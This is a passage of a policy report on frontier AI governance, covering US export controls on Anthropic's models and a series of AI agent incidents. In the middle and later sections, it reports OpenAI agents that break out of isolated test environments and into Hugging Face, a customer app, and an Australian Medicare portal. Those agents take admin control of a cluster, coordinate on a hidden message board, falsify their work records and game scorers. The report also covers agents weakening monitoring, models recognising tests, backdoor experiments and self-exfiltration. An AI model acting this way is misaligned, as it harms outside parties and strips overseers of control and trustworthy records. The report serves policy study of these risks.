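The first of the two provisions Commerce cited was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, a part of the 2018 Act that concerns "emerging and foundational technologies". An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

Section 4817 works in two stages. First, several agencies identify technologies essential to national security, in a process that must include public comment. Commerce then controls the technologies "identified pursuant to" that process, and it may start with an interim measure such as telling one person that a licence is required. Such a notice, called an is-informed letter, is therefore a quick way to carry out the second stage, but the text does not offer it as a way to skip the first.

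In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed the process before it wrote to Anthropic. Kessler later testified that the directive had no interagency review and needed none. That may be correct for is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't explain how Fable 5 became an identified technology.

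The second provision was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item covered by the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a few heavily sanctioned states such as Iran and North Korea. The typical end user is the intelligence arm of an army, such as Russia's GRU.

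This provision doesn't require the technology to be identified beforehand, so in that respect it suits an emergency better. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner in every country. A Canadian law firm doesn't pose the same risk as the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The government could answer that a Russian officer can pose as a Canadian lawyer online, and that only a worldwide rule would stop him. That is a reasonable practical argument, but it requires a very broad reading of the word "specific".

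BIS reviews licence applications under this provision with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was close to a ban in practice. Anthropic could not have expected to restore its service by seeking a licence for each customer.

### Is a model a controlled technology?

Both provisions apply only if there is a controllable item and someone exports it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might have meant to control.

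Export controls apply most easily to a model's weights, since the weights are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be the people best able to repair the safeguards.

A model's outputs might also count as controlled "technology", for example if it tells a user how to build a controlled weapon component. Just Security made a similar argument about missile-guidance code and radar designs, which a foreign adversary could try to obtain from a public model without access to its weights. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not particular kinds of answer. According to Mayer Brown, the letter also failed to identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, as the legal definition of technology requires.

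The letter restricted the last of the three, access to the running model, which is the hardest to fit into the regulations.

### Is remote access an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had addressed cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which answer a company's question about how the export rules apply to its situation. In one, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power is not subject to the regulations. Nixon Peabody (2011) explains that the customer who sends controlled data abroad is generally the exporter.

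In January 2011 BIS decided that a cloud company does not make a deemed export of its customers' data by employing foreign staff to maintain its servers. The company might still need a licence if those employees had access to other controlled technology, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.

The closest precedent is the opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) on software that customers use online without downloading it. According to DeButts (2014), the Bureau concluded that letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud does not export the software to them. A Fable 5 customer seems to be in the same position, because the customer types a question, Anthropic's computers run the model, and only the reply crosses the border.

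The government could reply that a frontier model is different, because BIS wrote the opinions about particular facts, long before a cloud service could write an exploit on request. It could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets someone reproduce much of a model's ability, that access might count as a transfer of technology.

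*Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers the distillation argument with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. A skilled person can, with much work, turn object code back into something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a deemed export, then the possibility of distillation probably should not make a model's answer to a question a deemed export either. But the comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

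In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

On 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible. Later analyses, which could draw on the letter's text, are more sceptical and more convincing. Commerce would have a reasonable case for controlling the weights, but a weak one for treating every foreign user's conversation with Fable 5 as an export.

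### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A court nearly had to decide whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software start-up, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to strike down the directive. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026).

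Legion also argued, on free-speech grounds, that a model and its answers are "informational materials". A provision usually called the Berman Amendment stops the president from using emergency economic powers to block such materials. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the export regulations lack this limit. However, section 4817 forbids Commerce to use that section's powers on technology described in section 1702(b), which contains the Berman Amendment. The argument might therefore have worked against section 4817, one of the two grounds in Lutnick's letter, but not against the other, section 744.22.

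Legion dropped the case once Anthropic's service returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. No judge ruled on any of these questions, so the government kept its reading of the law without having to defend it. A future challenger would also face the usual limits on court review of export decisions.

### GPT-5.6 and the charge of de facto licensing

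OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. The government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, and told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company described it as a short-term step. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

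No one has produced an order requiring OpenAI to wait. But the request came two weeks after Commerce used its export powers on OpenAI's main rival, and while Fable 5 was still offline.

Adam Conner draws on these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress. He argues that officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He thinks these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one creates it. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries that a president could use an unwritten system to reward friends and punish critics.

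Anthropic's history with the administration makes that worry hard to dismiss. The Pentagon was already fighting the company in court over its supply-chain designation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export directive. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. None of this proves retaliation, but a written standard that applied to every developer would have made the suspicion much easier to test.

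The administration says participation is voluntary, as stated in Executive Order 14409. Kessler described the directive as a response to the risks of one model, and told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. But when a congressman at the same hearing asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignored the process in the order, and that companies now knew this.

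That answer is the best evidence for Conner's argument, because the official in charge of export controls linked those controls directly to the voluntary scheme. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the pressure on developers, but it goes too far as a description of the law. Officials have shown that they can delay a release or interrupt a service for a few weeks, but a company willing to go to court would have a good chance of showing that they lacked the legal power to do so.

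The label is also too generous in one respect. An ordinary licensing system tells applicants what they must prove and usually how to appeal, but Anthropic was told neither. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models if it rests on a transparent statutory process, so its complaint was mostly about the procedure. Mayer Brown suggests that, under existing law, BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and place models with those features in a temporary category of the control list. This would be a modest improvement, but developers would at least know which models were at risk.

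### Does denying access work?

The case for acting quickly is that if a jailbreak gives foreign attackers a serious new weapon, the damage may be done before experts agree on how serious it was. Loveless sets out this reading in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, in which a cautious government stops the export first and settles the technical argument later. Even a temporary lead is useful if defenders use it to repair their software. The lag the UK AI Security Institute measured between closed and open models suggests that such a lead exists.

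The June directive made poor use of that time because it also took the models away from defenders. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. CEPA adds that the shutdown angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the directive, and advertised it as free of borders. They also cite the Japanese laboratory Sakana, which promoted its own model as carrying no export-control risk. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many models, they report that Chinese open models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

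These facts support a weaker conclusion than Graylin and Rosenwasser draw. Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 overnight in response to a letter, although it may have timed the release and certainly chose the slogan. Most of the growth on OpenRouter probably came before June, and price would explain much of it. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes switching models easy. A bank that had spent a year building on one model would switch more slowly.

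Foreign companies still have an incentive to choose a model they can download. A company that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government later decides. Anthropic can't offer its foreign customers the same assurance about Fable 5 while the Commerce Department reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

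## Models that escape, copy themselves or deceive

The NSA's hacking test and the export directive against Anthropic both concern what people might do with a model. But in June and July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into computers belonging to an American company and to the Australian government without being told to. The federal government has so far responded mainly with guidance, a hearing and a voluntary accord.

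The incidents involved agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A company can run thousands of agents from the same model at once, each with its own task, so an incident with 1,200 agents may involve only a few models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of capture-the-flag exercises. It ran the agents in isolated environments and used weaker safeguards than its customers get so that it could see what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

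The trouble began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note in shared internal software asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had cut off from it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' messages. OpenAI restarted the tests on 8 July, and the agents built a new message board the same day.

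METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

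The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and some internal credentials, and they copied private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the attack caused no death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure.

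Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day and announced its role on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

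The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. After reading the benchmark's published description, the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer as well as whether it was right. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't help them.

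OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. A developer rewards a model for completing tasks, and if the model sometimes succeeds by cheating, the training rewards the cheating too. This is called reward hacking. The models had also learned to keep trying when a task looked hopeless, and they were too ready to accept instructions from other agents. One agent wrote that running commands on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on.

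Some agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Because agents in similar situations behaved differently, a safety test with only a few runs could easily miss the problem.

A product-safety inspector might also have missed the problem, because the product on sale would have looked much safer than the system that broke into Hugging Face. In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied the monitor to the tests that led to the breach. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day beforehand.

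After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused some of its training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now expects staff to halt any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures are costly and address the right problem, but OpenAI chose them itself and could relax them when competition intensifies.

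Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI or from investigators it let in. METR's team spent six days on site and took no payment except about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The records were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and it calls these agents "often-unreliable". METR also acknowledges that, while drafting, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its findings, and there is no particular reason to doubt the main ones. Still, if the US government wanted to verify them, it would have no law written for that purpose.

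### The Medicare portal, and the cases at Google and Anthropic

The Australian break-in happened first, but it came to light two months after the one at Hugging Face. On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of its training. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

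The agent retrieved public and non-public data. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept its access. The direct harm seems to have been small, although that conclusion rests on the company's own review.

OpenAI handled the notification badly. It had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public, and staff found the message a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and he made it public on 23 September at the United Nations.

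OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its response. The model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Albanese replied that OpenAI had been constructive since the breach became public.

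Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic published a detailed report on several incidents in which its models had broken out.

Nobody knows how many similar cases there have been. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the Medicare breach when it happened, and OpenAI found it only because it went looking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom CNAS quotes, points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders than one that stays within their own systems. A company with good monitoring and a habit of publishing will also appear to have more incidents than a careless or secretive one, so it would be a mistake to rank developers by the number of cases they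 have disclosed.

### Can a model copy itself and keep running?

To replicate on its own, a model would have to get hold of its weights, move them past the developer's defences, find computers powerful enough to run them, and keep the copy going when people tried to shut it down. Researchers call the escape self-exfiltration, and it is especially serious because the developer loses most of its usual means of correcting the model or switching it off.

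*Off Target*, a March 2026 working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that researchers had already seen models resist shutdown and try to copy themselves to outside systems without permission. Even so, it says self-exfiltration was not a pressing concern as recently as 2025, because models lacked the hacking skill and independence to escape a reasonably secure environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also expressed doubt that current systems could cause a loss of control.

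Both assessments need updating after July. The agents at OpenAI reached the internet, stole credentials and took administrator control of a research cluster, and the company took days to notice. Those are several of the skills that replication requires. OpenAI's account doesn't report that any agent copied a model's weights, and doing so would not have raised the agents' test scores. The incident is therefore good evidence that the latest models have much of the ability needed to replicate, but it is weak evidence about whether they would use it that way.

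The agents did achieve a simpler kind of persistence. Each agent stopped when its run ended, but its notes stayed on the message board for later agents to use. A successor to the agent that founded the board chose a similar name and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. CNAS also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's constraints. A plan can survive in this way without anyone or anything copying the weights, so a rule about replication that covered only stolen weights would not apply.

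No US federal measure applies simply because a model copies itself. The test under Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking ability, and the order sets no consequences for an actual escape. The export rules might apply if a model's weights ended up on a foreign server, but the Commerce Department writes to companies about exports they might make, and here the company would be the victim of the escape.

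Fischer and Presta write that the European Commission's guidance, which isn't binding, counts cybersecurity breaches among the serious incidents that developers must report. A model that copied its own weights off a company's servers without permission would presumably qualify. State laws in California, New York and Illinois define reportable incidents narrowly, and no escape so far has clearly met the definition.

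Governments should act soon after a copy of a model gets out, before it has hurt anyone. A trigger specific to replication would let them do so, whereas most incident rules apply only after damage has occurred.

### Deception, and the tests it undermines

Some deceptive behaviour by models is ordinary enough that a customer would regard it as a product defect. CNAS cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, a 2025 model, on conversations typical of real use. GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things that its written reasoning showed it had not done. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a programming task so that it seemed to have succeeded.

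Other cases concern human supervision of models. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring and one had falsely denied doing so. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

During the Hugging Face incident, many agents tried to falsify the records of their own work. They expected the scorer to read these records, so they looked for ways to edit or delete them, and some learned to make it appear that they had run a different command. METR found false entries in roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale. People investigating a more serious incident would depend on the same kind of records.

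Frontier models also commonly cheat on tests. According to CNAS, METR found that at least one in six of the models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. On some of Anthropic's tests for misconduct, Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this recognition, so the normal test results had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was.

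Deception is hard to classify because it may do no harm by itself. If a model conceals that it skipped a step in a routine calculation, the customer may never be worse off. But almost every rule for frontier models relies on someone measuring or watching the model and getting a true result, so deception can make a rule fail without anyone breaking it. A model that deliberately did badly on the NSA's hacking test could score below the test's threshold. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could satisfy an auditor and then misbehave in a hospital.

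The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows that market regulation can deal with deception that causes no immediate injury. Software in the company's diesel cars recognised when a car was being tested in a laboratory and reduced the exhaust gases only then. American regulators did not have to identify anyone who had fallen ill, because misleading the regulator was an offence in itself. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, and the law could hold them and the company responsible. When a model learns to recognise tests as a by-product of its training, there may be no one who intended to mislead the regulator. A law could still make the company responsible for finding and reporting the problem, and California's SB 53 partly does this with a clause on models that deceive their developers.

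A careless rule could make deception harder to detect. One of the best ways to find it is to read a model's written reasoning, where models sometimes state that they intend to mislead. CNAS warns that training a model to stop producing such passages may only teach it to hide its intentions. An agency that rejected every model with incriminating passages in its reasoning would give developers a reason to train models this way. It would probably do better to reward developers for keeping the reasoning readable and disclosing what they find there, even when it is embarrassing.

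Testers also can't rely on standard methods to find a model's hidden behaviour. In an experiment described in the same paper, Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and then to cause harm. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further training meant to remove it. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence when the tester doesn't know how a model was trained. The experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise by accident, because the researchers created it on purpose.

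### What the federal government has done

On 29 September, six days after Albanese's announcement, President Trump and the heads of major AI companies presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord also covers protections against models accidentally getting into systems, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

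The accord is voluntary, though CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also calls it "morally binding" in its title. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is less generous, summing up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

That is a fair summary of the enforcement, but external audits could still be useful. An auditor in June might have asked why OpenAI's monitor did not cover its hacking tests. The value of audits depends largely on whether the auditors can examine internal models and whether anyone outside the company sees their findings. The White House has considered turning the commitments into binding rules, according to Open Magazine. However, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*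 that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The next day a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists witnesses including the president of METR, the head of the testing company Apollo Research, a law professor and an executive from Dragos, an industrial security firm. The subcommittee usually handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Its interest suggests that some senators see rogue agents as a danger to the general public, though a hearing does not change anyone's legal duties.

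In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes them as voluntary. The NSA's involvement connects the guidance to national security, but a company can ignore it without legal penalty.

The guidance addresses real weaknesses. OpenAI missed early warnings in May and sent its notice about the Medicare breach to a public inbox. But OpenAI already had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, which it is now strengthening, so having a plan was not enough. A company also has to make sure that an employee who notices something odd can reach the person with the authority to stop later tests.

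None of these three measures binds a company, and neither does the review under Executive Order 14409. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout. The binding duties come from the states and the EU, whose AI Office has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Private and public plaintiffs have also begun to test older laws in court.

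Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the incidents became public. It would require companies to disclose significant AI risks and incidents. CNAS supports mandatory reporting, including for internal models. It also wants the White House to extend the framework under Executive Order 14409 to powerful models that companies use only internally. The president could do this quickly, and it would close an obvious gap. But the framework is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could still stay out. The reporting bill would do more if its definition of an incident included break-ins that injured nobody.

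### When the state itself uses the model

The argument for calling misalignment a security matter is simplest when the user is an army or an intelligence agency. Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu make this argument in *Off Target*. Security agencies want models to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberattacks, but until recently the models weren't good enough for much of this work. As they improve, *Off Target* argues, the main obstacle to using them will be whether the agencies can trust them.

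Armed forces have long dealt with unreliable equipment. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers could find that error by going through the code, but nobody can inspect a frontier model's weights in the same way.

Unlike unreliability, misalignment can also become more harmful as a system becomes more capable. A more capable version of an inaccurate targeting system should hit the right target more often. But if the system has learned to aim at the wrong kind of target, greater capability makes it better at hitting those targets.

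Such an error can stay hidden during testing. The paper gives the example of a simple game-playing agent trained to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the course, so the agent learned to go right and seemed successful. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. War is full of situations that are missing from the training data, and the enemy will try to create more of them. That is a good reason to expect hidden misalignment to appear more often in military use than in an office, though the paper acknowledges that there has been little research on the question.

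Developers generally train their models to be honest and to avoid harm, but an intelligence agency may need a model to keep secrets, deceive an adversary or help plan an attack. The model would have to do these things only when authorised, and the same limit would apply to how it treated its own operators. Human intelligence officers face the same demand, but agencies have had much longer to learn how to select and supervise people.

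The paper treats two uses as the most worrying because their damage might be irreversible. One is offensive hacking, in which an agency would give a model the skills and network access it would need to escape. The other is AI research, since a misaligned model that helped build its successor could pass on its faults.

The Defense Department is more relaxed. Its AI strategy of January 2026 accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That trade-off may be reasonable for a model that drafts supply orders, which an officer can check, but it is much harder to defend for a model with access to weapons or the open internet. The July incident, four months after the paper appeared, made the paper's concern about capable hacking models look well founded.

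The paper proposes exercises in which a team plays the part of a misaligned model, with the same access the real one would have, and tries to get past the controls. The agency would then learn whether its controls work without proving that the model is trustworthy. The paper also suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can be used to check another's. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has made that harder by removing one of the few developers with a frontier model.

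Federal law does impose some binding duties in this area, although they fall on the government. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them. A developer that wants to sell to those agencies will have to meet the standards, but they won't apply to its internal models unless it offers those for sale.

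## The EU AI Act: security risks handled by a market regulator

The EU's AI Act exempts armies and intelligence agencies and places duties on the companies that develop models, whereas US federal law places its few binding duties on the government as a user of AI. Some of the companies' duties concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over models. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the companies' duties. It also checks whether some chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine.

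### What the Act leaves to national governments

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a law about the EU's single market. Its opening lines give its legal basis as Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that businesses can trade across borders, and Article 16 concerns personal data. Neither gives the EU power over defence or espionage. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the member states' responsibility. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, cites that article as one reason for excluding military uses from the Act.

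The exclusion is in Article 2(3) of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces. The Act must not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body exercises them. It also does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. The Act does not cover a targeting program that a company builds for one army, but it does cover a frontier model on sale to the public, even if a defence ministry is among the customers. The model's developer still has duties under the Act, although the ministry's use of the model for defence is exempt.

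An analysis on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog predicts problems at this boundary, partly because national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. A model that helped an attacker shut down a country's power grid would threaten both. The AI Office could act against the developer under the Act, and the country's government could act against the same danger under its own security laws, within limits set by the EU's courts.

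EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups the Act with laws in South Korea and Vietnam that treat AI as a product. That describes most of the Act well, but it describes the chapter on general-purpose models less well. Product-safety law is usually about whether something on sale is defective, whereas this chapter starts with how capable a model is.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

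Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread widely through the products that others build on them. Any such risk, even that of an epidemic, must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because so many people use the model or because of its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

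The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a model enters this class. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The total includes computing used to generate artificial training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes computing used for safety tests, so more testing doesn't bring a model closer to the threshold.

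A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing a model will need before the main training run begins. The Commission may therefore hear of a model months before the public does. Executive Order 14409, by comparison, lets developers choose whether to approach the government.

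The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, even though it is above the threshold. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission has ruled out in advance the argument that good safeguards have removed the risk. The Act thus classifies a model by what it can do, much as an export-control list classifies a laser, and safeguards count only towards meeting the resulting duties. If the Commission intends to reject the developer's case, it must send the developer a draft decision, hear the reply, give access to the file and explain its reasons.

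The level that counts as "most advanced" is not fixed, and the Commission expects it to rise over time. This should help with the many trailing models that Kumar and Manning forecast, although each developer would have to make its own case.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. After designation, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The power to designate models may eventually matter more than the threshold, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, as Kaplan's figures for Claude illustrate.

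The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk, so a Chinese open-weight model on the EU market may have duties under the Act while falling outside the White House's framework. Enforcing those duties would be harder, because a recall can't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

### The duties and the four named risks

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. It leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice.

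The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so, and it can expect more requests for information. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework, which describes how they manage risk in general, and a report on each model. If the Commission fines a signatory, it may count the commitments the company made under the Code in the company's favour.

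The Code names four systemic risks that developers must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, which means using a model to attack computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

The classified American test covers only cyber offence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside cyber offence, which an intelligence agency would be unlikely to do.

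The Code treats autonomous replication and deception as possible causes of a loss of control, without giving either its own heading. The Commission's guidelines go further on replication by listing the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights among the events a developer must report. This requirement is close to the early trigger for replication that US law lacks.

There is no similar trigger for deception. If a model hid its abilities during a test, the developer would have a misleading evaluation but probably nothing to report. The AI Office could object only if it found out, perhaps by testing the model itself.

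The Act has no separate rule for jailbreaks either. If the AI Office had dealt with the Amazon technique that led to the American export directive, it would probably have asked whether Anthropic was doing enough to reduce the risk of cyber offence. A jailbreak that harmed nobody would be hard to describe as a serious incident.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a serious incident?

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results. It refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, but the AI Office applies it to general-purpose models too. The attack by OpenAI's agents fits it badly:

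| Required result | What happened at Hugging Face | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A death or serious harm to someone's health | None reported | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The agents controlled at least one server of a site for sharing AI models | Almost certainly not |
| A breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | The agents took a limited amount of private data and some credentials | Possibly |
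| Serious harm to property or the environment | Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion | Doubtful |

The rights limb is the most promising for the Commission, because personal data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But "private" data may just mean data that Hugging Face had not published. If the agents took only test questions and passwords, it is hard to see whose rights they infringed. If they took personal details of people in Europe, the limb could apply. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents' breaches affected any organisations based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

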